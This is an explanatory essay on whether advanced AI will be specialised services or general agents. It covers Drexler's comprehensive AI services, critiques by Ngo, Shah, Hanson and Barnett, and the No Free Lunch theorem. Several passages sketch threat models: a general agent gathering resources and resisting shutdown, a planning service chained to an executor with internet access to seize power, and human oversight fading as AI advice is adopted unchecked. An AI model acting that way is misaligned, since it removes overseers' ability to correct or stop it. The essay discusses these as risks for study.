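# Will Future AI Be Specialised or General? Predicting the Design of AI Systems and What It Means for Safety

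## What makes an AI system specialised or general?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many things they can do. A chess program only plays chess, while OpenAI's ChatGPT can write computer code, draft and translate letters, and answer questions about medicine. Researchers call the chess program specialised (or narrow, or task-specific) and the model behind ChatGPT general-purpose. Both kinds are widely used, but people disagree about whether many specialised systems or a few general ones will matter more as AI becomes more capable. The answer matters for safety because many warnings about advanced AI concern a single, broadly capable system with its own goals.

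The usual definitions go by what a system can do. Narrow AI, writes the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes from deliberate training for one task or a small set of tasks, and its developers have to retrain it before it can do anything new. General-purpose AI handles a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody explicitly trained it for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, go by how developers built the system. On their account a task-specific system starts from a task: developers collect examples with the correct answers attached, say old loan applications and a record of who repaid, and train the system to reproduce the answers. Developers of a general-purpose model start with no such task in mind. (Legal definitions tend to mix the two approaches.)

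These definitions usually classify systems the same way, but they can disagree because "general" covers at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. For example, a hospital might take a general-purpose model, train it further on X-ray images and use it only for X-rays. The model would have broad training but a narrow use, and no one would know what else it could still do without testing it.

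### Four properties

Breadth of training is the variety of data and tasks that shaped the system, and it has little to do with how many objectives the developers set. Aguirre thinks it is misleading when people call language models narrow because their basic training consists of one exercise, predicting words. He seems right, because the words come from proofs, recipes, court judgments and computer programs, and predicting all of them well takes many different abilities.

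Breadth of ability is the range of things the system does well when somebody asks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 has mastered a single task, such as one game, and cannot carry the skill over even to a close relative. Level 2 covers a family of similar tasks, level 3 several families that call on different mental capacities, level 4 most of what human minds do and level 5 all of it. (Whether humans themselves deserve to be called general is in dispute.)

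Breadth is also different from skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) separates the two by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate them in their "Levels of AGI" framework. They classify the chess engine Stockfish as narrow but "superhuman", their highest level of performance, in a table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

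The people who deploy an AI system decide how broad its task is, and they can make the task much narrower than the system's abilities. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) writes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that "bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". His favourite example is translation. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he pointed out that a translator does better work if it knows about history, human motives and, for a chemistry book, chemistry. A translation system with all the knowledge in the world would still take in text in one language and put out text in another.

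Independence of action is how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step. Tool AI, at one end, supplies information or a bounded result and leaves action to people. (Aguirre uses "tool AI" more loosely, for any system that people can guarantee control over, even a quite capable one.) Agents, at the other end, choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. No sharp line divides the two. By Drexler's rough test, a system is an agent if it is best thought of as aiming at goals, planning and interacting with the world, as a self-driving car is.

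Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy from 0 to 5, and their scores for real systems show that it is only loosely tied to generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the "Levels of AGI" framework also treats autonomy as a separate axis and does not require it for generality.

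### Four systems compared

Four examples show how the properties combine.

| System | Training | Ability | Job | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow: games of chess | One game | Playing chess | Picks every move, but acts only on the board |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: molecular data | A family of related tasks | Predicting structures | Very low: returns a prediction |
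| Chatbot used only for translation | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Low: responds to each request |
| Personal agent that browses and buys | Broad | Broad | Broad | High, with approval for some steps |

A chess engine can be surprisingly independent, but independence matters for safety when a system can affect something people care about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at 3 for autonomy. They give the same score to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from the company Anthropic, when it has tools such as a web browser. AlphaGo chooses its moves without human help, and is harmless because those moves change only the position on a board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score this separately, as efficacy, and give AlphaGo 1 out of 5.

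AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, has been classified as both specialised and general. Aguirre lists it as narrow AI, and so do Kerry and Mishra (2025) in *The myth of the monolith*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a later version, AlphaFold 3, in its table of general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to other problems, including how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them. The difference in versions may explain part of the disagreement, but most of it comes from how finely one counts tasks. A biochemist counts these problems as several tasks, while someone comparing AlphaFold with ChatGPT counts them as one.

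The translation chatbot is a general-purpose model instructed to do nothing but translate. Its training and abilities are broad, but its task is narrow, and it acts only when a user types something.

OpenAI's Dots are a current example of the personal agent. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these assistants complete tasks on a user's computer without waiting for a request. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops in price after the user buys it, and the agent notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), and a linked feature called Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval. Only these approvals keep Dots from the far end of the independence scale, and they are a product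 decision that OpenAI could reverse without retraining anything.

### How developers make a model

Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. To train a network, developers give it examples, measure its error and adjust the weights to reduce that error.

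Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a general-purpose model. Developers gather an enormous collection of text, often with images and audio. They hide a word, have the network predict it, compare the prediction with the real word and adjust the network's weights. Engineers call this self-supervision because the correct answers come from the data rather than from human markers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, a broadly trained model from which developers can make more specialised versions.

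Pretraining on everything can make a network good at particular tasks because of transfer, the use of what it learned on some tasks to do better on others. During pretraining, the network develops internal representations of words and how they relate. Wang and colleagues attribute its ability to do tasks it wasn't trained for to these representations.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. They might use thousands of good answers to customers' questions, or many radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. The scores may reflect the preferences of human raters. In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether the answer is right or the code runs.

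Finally, developers build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Extra software around a model, known as scaffolding, can give it memory and tools and let it work through a plan step by step. Scaffolding turns a language model into an agent, so the same base model can score very differently on the Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scales depending on what its developers connect it to.

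None of this determines the network's architecture, which is what its layers compute and how information flows between them, as distinct from the data and the training method. Most leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its key component is attention, which calculates how much each part of the input should count in interpreting the others.

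People often say "a new architecture" when they mean a new way of training. The move to transformers was a change of architecture because it changed the structure of the networks. The "reasoning" models that followed from 2024, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, came mostly from changes in training. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by keeping the network design of its earlier model V3 and adding rounds of reinforcement learning. Software engineers also use "architecture" for the way a product's components fit together, which is usually what Drexler means by it.

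A network's architecture is a poor guide to whether a system is general. Wang and colleagues treat transformers and huge parameter counts as current design habits with no necessary link to generality. A transformer trained only on chess games could be a chess engine. Reinforcement learning is not tied to generality either, since it was used to train both AlphaGo, which is specialised, and ChatGPT, which is more general. AI could therefore become much more general or much more specialised without any change in architecture.

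### Three routes to a specialised system

A developer who wants a system for one job can train it from scratch on narrow data. This older method makes the system easier to test, because the developer can run it on held-back examples with known answers and count the mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate a general-purpose model as neatly, because there is no single task to measure it against. A specialised system's scope is also predictable. Aguirre observes that a strong chess program will make moves that no human foresaw, but it will not start doing something other than playing chess.

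The second option is to adapt a base model, which can take little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. The developer also doesn't need to know how the original model was made. Wang and colleagues say adaptation is less common for simple predictive systems, where starting from scratch is usually easier. For their purposes, a general-purpose model fine-tuned for one prediction task is still general-purpose, because it relies on the representations it acquired in pretraining. That is a reasonable choice for a regulator, who needs to know where a system's risks came from, but someone asking what jobs AI systems will do has better reason to call it a specialised system built from a general-purpose model.

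The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and restrict its use through written instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on which tools it can access. The translation chatbot is restricted this way, as are many customer-service chatbots that companies run on another firm's model. These restrictions are easy to impose and just as easy to remove. A developer could turn the translator into a tutor in an afternoon by changing its instructions, but no instructions would make a chess engine translate.

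These routes make it hard to predict the future of AI from the products on sale. Kerry and Mishra see development producing both narrow systems for particular domains and broad ones for general interaction, and they conclude that AI is plural. They may well be right, but a thousand specialised products could be a thousand separately trained networks or one base model given a thousand sets of instructions, and a customer might never notice the difference. The difference matters for safety because a flaw in a shared base model could appear in every product at once.

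### Learning and competence

Drexler's report also distinguishes learning from performance. He writes that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. The two usually go together in people, which makes them easy to confuse, but if a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognise the intelligence in the expert's solutions. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that can stay fixed. A system trained by reinforcement learning receives no rewards once it is in use.

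AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) nonetheless classes it as narrow, because it learned through millions of practice games and not by generalising from one game to the next. The learning procedure was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

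Drexler thinks that confusing competence with learning distorts ideas about very advanced AI. If competent systems had to keep learning, any highly capable system would keep changing and be hard to predict. But if a system can be competent without continuing to learn, general ability could belong to a process that keeps producing new, stable, specialised systems. Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" model builds on this idea, with a collection of task-focused services providing general intelligence.

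The separation Drexler described is less clean now than when he wrote. Aguirre's definition of general-purpose AI includes learning new tasks while in use, and present models do this. A user can describe an unfamiliar task and supply a few examples, and the model often manages it with no change to its weights. OpenAI advertises that its Dots learn what matters to each user. Drexler's point still holds in a weaker form, because developers can freeze a model's weights and wipe its memory, but a frozen model can still pick up tasks that its developers never considered.

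### Why the question matters for safety

Much of the theory of AI risk starts by imagining one general agent with a long-term goal and the ability to act on it almost anywhere. Whatever its goal, such an agent has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Drexler objects that this picture idealises a human decision-maker and then treats the result as a model of intelligence in general. In his talk, he complained that people who say "AGI" mean an AGI agent, as though a general system had to be an agent. He still grants in his report that others have argued persuasively that AI could end up as a rational, mind-like superintelligence, by design or by accident. He says the crucial question is how many of the possible paths lead there.

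Aguirre is far more alarmed about where AI is heading, but he too thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in a single system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a specialised agent can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once, as a general one might.

So the forecast that future AI will be general can come true in ways that have very different consequences. The argument about resources and off-switches applies to systems that act independently in pursuit of a far-reaching goal, and neither broad training nor broad ability is enough to make a system do that. The argument barely applies to a translation service, even one running on the most knowledgeable model in the world. It would apply much more strongly if the same model were connected to a browser, a password manager and a means of payment,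 and asked to look after someone's affairs indefinitely.

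## Why did Eric Drexler expect a collection of specialised services?

The best-known AI systems of 2018 each did one thing, such as translating text (Google Translate) or playing Go (AlphaGo). In January 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, published Drexler's book-length argument that very advanced AI could be similarly specialised. He expected specialised systems to keep improving until they far outperformed people at their tasks, and to multiply until they covered almost anything a person might want done. Together the systems would have general intelligence, though no single one would have it alone. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

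Drexler was arguing against the picture of AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book is mostly about a single machine that becomes far cleverer than its makers and pursues its own goals. Drexler thought such a machine was possible but an odd thing to expect, given how people build AI.

### From research to services

People create AI systems through research and development. They choose a problem, decide what kinds of solution to consider, specify a measure of success, run an optimisation procedure and test what it finds. By 2017 researchers had begun to automate parts of this work, using programs to search for better network designs, training algorithms and training settings, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

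Drexler argues that this would go further. If advances in AI let people gradually automate any human task, they will also let people gradually automate AI research, because its tasks are human tasks. Each step will speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop like this in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers pictured it as one machine rewriting itself. In Drexler's version, one system designs chips, another compares training methods, and a third builds test problems. The improvements go into the next generation of all these systems, so none of them has to rewrite itself.

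Drexler had taken a similar position in nanotechnology, his earlier field. Richard Ngo points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler had come to advocate manufacturing with atomic precision instead of tiny machines that copy themselves. In both fields, he proposed developing the powerful technology without self-copying machines or self-improving agents.

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. One service can therefore contain others. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent that contains separate services for perceiving the road, planning a route and steering. Services typically deliver a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. This rules out a system whose job never ends and may require any amount of money or computing power, but it doesn't limit how intelligent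 a service can be or rule out agents such as the car.

Automating the development of new services makes the collection general. Suppose archivists want to index a century of handwritten shipping records in Portuguese, and no existing service can do it. One service would talk to the archivists to work out what they want. Others would propose a design, reuse existing handwriting and translation services, train whatever part is missing and test the whole. After the release, others would watch for errors and collect complaints for the next version.

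Drexler separates this development work from the finished product. A translation service doesn't need the equipment used to build AI systems. Self-driving cars don't each need to learn from their own trips either, because their makers can pool data from millions of miles of driving a day, train one improved version and send it to every car. The product stays fixed between upgrades, so people can test a stable version.

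A person is general largely because they can learn to do new things. A collection that can build a service for any new task has the same open-ended ability, even if no single service does. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in CAIS means much the same as the "general" in AGI. Anyone who thinks a general agent could do more than the full collection must therefore think the collection can't be built, or that its parts won't work together.

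He offered all this as both a forecast and a recommendation. He thought developers were already working this way and should continue, because it was efficient and avoided the most dangerous designs. This makes the forecast harder to score, because the recommendation could be good even if developers didn't follow it.

### Why a general agent would add so little

People had given Drexler two reasons to think that a general agent was more or less unavoidable. The first was that AI that improves itself would turn into such an agent. He thought he had answered this by arguing that the improvement could be spread over a whole research process. The second was that a general agent would be so useful that nobody could resist building it.

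Drexler argued that people value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. None of these jobs needs every ability. A customer who wants everything needs access to the whole collection, and one service could coordinate the others and take all the customer's requests. To the customer, this would feel like a cooperative general agent, and it is hard to see what a real one would add.

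In a 2019 *Book Review* on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explains the idea by analogy with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers were free to build the car, the crane and the gun, each of which beats the body at its job. Alexander thought the same would hold for minds, and he saw no reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go.

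Drexler also thought general agents would be harder to build than specialised services. An agent that does both chemistry and law has to do the work of a chemistry service, a legal service and some means of coordinating them, and its builders must also fit all of this into one autonomous system. Agents seem simpler only because people don't ask what is inside them. Drexler expected building them to take conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services could come from ordinary engineering.

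A collection is easier to check, too. Engineers can test a vision component separately and reuse it once they trust it. They can set one system to find faults in another's proposals, which works best when the two really are independent. (Drexler has a further set of arguments, about whether such services would have any reason to seek power.)

Drexler wrote that "it seems likely that AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented", because many people want to fulfil the old dream of building it and advanced services would make that easier. But he expected very capable services to come first, and the practical reasons for going further to be weak. By the time somebody built a general agent anyway, the world would have superhuman help in containing it. For the period before that, he worried about criminals with access to powerful services, and about applications that people love but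 that harm them.

### Hanson's many small pieces

Alexander asked his readers whether anyone had said this before, and many named Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Since 2008 Hanson had been debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes this in his own terms as one AI becoming far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours.

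Hanson expected AI to arrive in many small pieces from many places, because he thought intelligence itself consisted of many small pieces. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. For most big systems, he thought, getting a lot of detail right mattered much more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly argued that an insect is intelligent largely because it can do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, even though AI researchers might feel that they can already reproduce its core functions. If he is right, no single project could get far ahead of the others by discovering one central trick.

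When Drexler's report came out, Hanson (2019) welcomed it in *How lumpy AI services?* as similar to his own view. He distinguished his argument with Yudkowsky, about whether innovation comes in big lumps, from Drexler's, about whether tasks come in big lumps. Tasks are lumpy in this sense if a large bundle of them is so much cheaper to do in one system that nobody would divide it.

Hanson thought economists already knew a good deal about questions like this. Firms grow where work needs tight coordination and where contracts with outsiders are hard to write. Elsewhere smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and capitalism did not end up with just the handful of giant firms that Marx and Engels expected, an outcome many people still find plausible. Hanson expected something similar for AI. Current networks have a loose, hard-to-read structure, but he thought it a vast exaggeration to conclude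 that much larger systems would have little structure at all.

The comparison with firms is a good one, but it doesn't favour Hanson as clearly as he suggests. Its conclusion depends on how closely intellectual tasks are connected, and economists don't know that any better than anyone else. Even if AI consisted of many small systems, they wouldn't have to be services. Alexander noticed that Hanson had earlier argued about the number of AIs without claiming that they wouldn't be agents.

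### Tasks that do not come apart

Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed with much of it. He thought it quite likely that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. He suggested that an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to take over most of their work, without understanding law as lawyers do.

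Ngo's main objection was that it is hard to make sure each service is safe if the services are very powerful, and hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak. Most of his argument supports the second point, and he uses his own essay as the example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

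Ngo's objection left room for modules, since a single system can have distinct parts, as the brain does. But he doubted that people could specify the modules, or even understand them, without their systems performing far worse than ones that worked out their own internal divisions. Experience already supported this doubt, as researchers had often got better results by training one network "end to end", from raw input to final answer, than by dividing the job into stages that made sense to them.

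Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, drew the same lesson in his summary of Drexler's report. End-to-end training had won in computer vision and language, and seemed to be winning in robotics, so he expected a single agent to beat a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build one. He later argued, more carefully, that each task has some amount of data, computing power and model size beyond which the unified approach wins, and that harder tasks require more. At any moment, then, collections of parts do the hardest tasks and single networks do the easier ones, with the boundary shifting as data, computing power and model size grow. This seems to me closer to the truth than either simple forecast, because it explains why both sides could always find examples.

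Drexler answered, in correspondence with Shah, that a broad set of tasks has no single input and output to train between. Few direct links connect organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, so a designer gains little by fusing the systems that handle them. But Ngo had already given a reason to doubt this. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably less work to build those once, in one system. It would save even more work if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service but the kind of AGI that people were originally worried about.

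The following year, Ngo (2020) developed this into a general distinction in *AGI safety from first principles*, which contrasts two ways for AI to become good at many things. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand new tasks with little or no specific training because it generalises from earlier experience. Ngo compares the task-based approach to the way people harnessed electricity, which is powerful and has almost unlimited uses, but still required people to invent the lamp, the motor and the telegraph one by one. CAIS is a forecast that AI will develop in this way, except that the work of inventing each application will be automated.

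Some jobs don't fit that comparison well. Alexander's example is planning a defence against nuclear attack, where there are hardly any past cases to train on and people rely on common sense from many other areas of life. According to Alexander, Drexler agreed that such work needs broad reasoning and learning on the fly, but replied that a system which supplies them is still providing a service. That may be true, but it uses the word very broadly, and Ngo complained that a fuzzy notion of "service" had merely replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI.

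A blunter objection in the discussion under Shah's summary was that somebody would build a general agent anyway. They could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair access to the internet. Anyone who believed that the first general agent could take over the world would have a strong motive to try. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't count this system as an AGI agent, since nobody would have trained it as a whole towards one long-term goal and people could read each plan before it was carried out.

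That safeguard only works while people keep reading the plans. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice, or on the way another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up with one combined system told to do something like "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous, and told Ngo he considered it more relevant than other threats.

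### The missing base model

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the report had missed how such models would change the economics of specialisation. He had understood it to predict that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, starting with the cheapest, and that automation would spread slowly through the economy. Training a separate model for each task was reasonable in 2018, when training cost little, but it is extremely wasteful when decent performance takes around 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers instead train one base model on broad data and adapt it to each task for a small fraction of the cost.

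He illustrated the difference with invented numbers. In one case, automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. In the other, building a general base model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but each additional task costs $1 trillion from scratch and only $1 billion with the base model.

| Tasks automated | Each from scratch | One base model, then adapted |
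|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

With enough tasks, the saving approaches the ratio between the cost of starting from scratch and the cost of adapting, which is 1,000 to 1 here. If adapting cost $500 billion per task, the saving could never exceed 2 to 1. So the argument depends on adaptation being cheap. It often is for language tasks, where researchers have successfully fine-tuned strong models on only 1,000 examples. It is less clear that adaptation would be cheap for stacking boxes, one of Barnett's examples, because somebody also has to build the robot.

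If companies built each service from scratch, they would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the rest over decades. If they instead adapt a base model, they can automate almost nothing until it is ready and almost everything soon afterwards. Barnett noted that this is one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. He qualified this by adding that models become general gradually, with GPT-4 more general than GPT-3, and GPT-3 more general than GPT-2. He also expected only a few firms to be able to afford the best base models, so the services might be specialised but would all depend on those firms.

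Barnett still gave Drexler credit for expecting millions of AIs rather than one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter disputed even that, saying that the millions were copies of the same few models, with the same memories and nearly the same values, and that the field had ended up with "three big labs with three big foundation models". Barnett replied that GPT-4 didn't plot or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals, and that OpenAI sold a bounded service, as Drexler had said.

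They were partly counting different things. Ngo had distinguished between a trained system and its copies a year earlier, in Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that end-to-end training favours one system because it shapes all the parts to work together, and that easy copying then turns that system into many. He didn't expect having many copies to make AI much safer, because they would have good goals only if the original did.

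### Drexler's own review, and the view from 2026

In 2023, Drexler judged that his report's abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization", because a model with broad knowledge is easy to adapt to a particular service through further training or just instructions.

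The principle is consistent with specialised services, but not with Drexler's 2019 claim that general ability would be found in the collection of services. Much of that ability is now in each base model before anyone builds a service from it. Alexander had written that a future service for running political campaigns would be no more able to design a rocket than Photoshop is to handle a spreadsheet. In 2026 the campaign service is quite likely to be a general-purpose model with a page of instructions, and without that page it will try to design a rocket if asked.

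Drexler also conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that putting broad abilities into one system would be forbiddingly complicated. He now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than teams of task-focused ones, and he attributed interest in unitary agents to habit, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

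Other parts of the forecast have held up well. Companies sell AI mostly as services, and ChatGPT is a product that combines several models. Developers use AI to make AI, for instance by having strong models write training examples for other models, and this doesn't require any system to modify itself. Drexler also expected AI to use the mass of human writing to learn to predict what people approve of, and by 2023 he could say that this had happened.

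AIs now also work in teams. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe, with some scepticism, a demonstration at Google's 2026 developer conference in which a few dozen subagents built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. As in CAIS, a large job was divided into narrower ones. But the subagents were presumably general-purpose models with different assignments, not specialists trained for each part. Ngo's worry that people would have to design the divisions has also faded somewhat, because the system that receives the prompt can now do much of the dividing.

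Drexler's critics didn't foresee everything either. In 2019 Ngo thought the first general system would most likely be an open-ended agent, and he noted that many researchers expected to build such a system by training agents in simulated worlds. Language models instead became general mostly by predicting text, without acting in a world, and developers added tools and longer tasks later. Ngo's remark that a shared set of faculties would take fewer resources than many separate ones has proved much more accurate.

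Drexler's claim that there would be little practical reason to build general agents has held up worst. OpenAI sells one, called Dots, and the scaffolding that turns a language model into an agent resembles the contraption that the commenter under Shah's summary described. Drexler could fairly reply that Dots is not what he meant by an AGI agent, because it doesn't rewrite itself and it asks for approval before it spends money. But customers who want an assistant to handle whatever comes up are already paying for generality and independence in the same product. In 2019, Drexler expected a well-coordinated set of services to satisfy such customers.

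## Do mathematical limits favour specialised systems?

Drexler's case for specialised services was mostly about engineering. He thought they would be easier to build and check than a general agent, and just as useful. Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues argue for specialisation on more basic grounds in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They claim that no finite system can be truly general and that the field should stop aiming at AGI. One of the four is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and had recently left his post as head of AI research at Meta.

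They start with people, whom almost everyone takes as the model of a general intelligence. On their view, evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier than playing chess, but computers mastered chess first, a reversal known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. People call him good at chess because they compare him with other people, and their own intelligence feels general to them because they can't perceive their blind spots.

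Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that focuses its energy on a limited set of tasks should beat one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share then shrinks to nothing. They see the same pressure in nature, where a generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one environment, and in markets, where firms that don't do anything well enough disappear. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry".

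They would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It wouldn't need to have all these skills at once. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill.

Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI avoids the faults of existing definitions of AGI. If "general" covers everything computable, nobody can build such a system. If it covers only what humans do, "general" is the wrong word. And if it means outperforming humans at a long list of jobs, testers would need an endless supply of benchmarks. But SAI has a version of this last problem. To measure how fast a system learns, somebody has to choose what it should learn, and the paper leaves open what makes a task useful.

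### The No Free Lunch theorem

The mathematical argument for specialised systems rests on a result about search that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Suppose a baker wants to find the best oven temperature for a new loaf. Each temperature has a score, and the objective function is the rule that connects temperatures to scores. The baker doesn't know this function and can only try temperatures one at a time. A search algorithm is a procedure for choosing what to try next, given the results so far.

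Wolpert and Macready compared search algorithms over every possible objective function, counting each function equally. They found that all algorithms do equally well on average. In symbols, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m^y | f, m, a₂)

Here f is an objective function, m is the number of different points the algorithm has tried, and d_m^y is the list of scores it found, in order. P is the probability of getting that list. If an algorithm involves no chance, P is always 0 or 1, so each side counts the functions on which its algorithm finds that list, and the two counts are always equal. An algorithm that always climbs towards higher scores is therefore no better at finding the highest score, averaged over all functions, than one that always goes downhill.

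For example, if there are only two points, A and B, each with a score of 0 or 1, there are four possible functions.

| Function | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm that gets one try can query A or B. Querying A gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 on the four functions, an average of 1/2. Querying B gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also averages 1/2. The first result doesn't help with a second try either, because if A scores 1, B is still equally likely to score 0 or 1.

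If we drop function 2, the only one in which B beats A, then querying A gives 0, 1 and 1, an average of 2/3. Querying B gives 0, 0 and 1, an average of 1/3. An algorithm that queries A now scores twice as high on average as one that queries B. An algorithm can also now learn from a query, because if A scores 0, B must score 0 as well.

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, use the condition that the tie holds for a set of functions if and only if shuffling the points always turns a function in the set into one that is also in the set. Swapping A and B turns function 3 into function 2, so removing only function 2 breaks the condition. Of the 15 sets that can be made from the four functions, 7 satisfy it. With ten points instead of two, the share falls to about 1 in 10^305.

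That figure is less decisive than it looks, because it counts all sets of functions equally, and we have no reason to think that real problems are equally likely to come from any of them. A better reason to doubt that real problems satisfy the condition is that similar inputs often give similar results. For example, nearby oven temperatures produce similar loaves, and randomly relabelling the dial would destroy that pattern.

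Wolpert and Macready wrote that a practitioner's problems will certainly not be spread evenly over all functions, and that decades of work on planning travelling salesmen's routes had produced algorithms that suit those problems. But they added that the existence of such a pattern is not in itself a reason to prefer one algorithm. In the small case, suppose someone knows that either function 2 or function 3 is missing, with equal probability, but not which. Querying A is then worth 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so the average is back to 1/2. Because an algorithm has to fit the actual pattern, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* calls the escape from the theorem a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

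### One learner for many problems

Wolpert and Macready's theorem rules out an algorithm that is best on every conceivable problem. The argument for specialised AI also requires that the problems people care about have too little in common for one system to handle, which the proof does not cover. An algorithm that suited every task in the human economy would still be "specialised" in the theorem's sense, because those tasks are a minute fraction of all possible functions.

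In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real tasks have simplicity in common. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that produces the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the list of results. Nearly all possible data resemble the coin tosses. Of all binary strings of a given length, at most 1 in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

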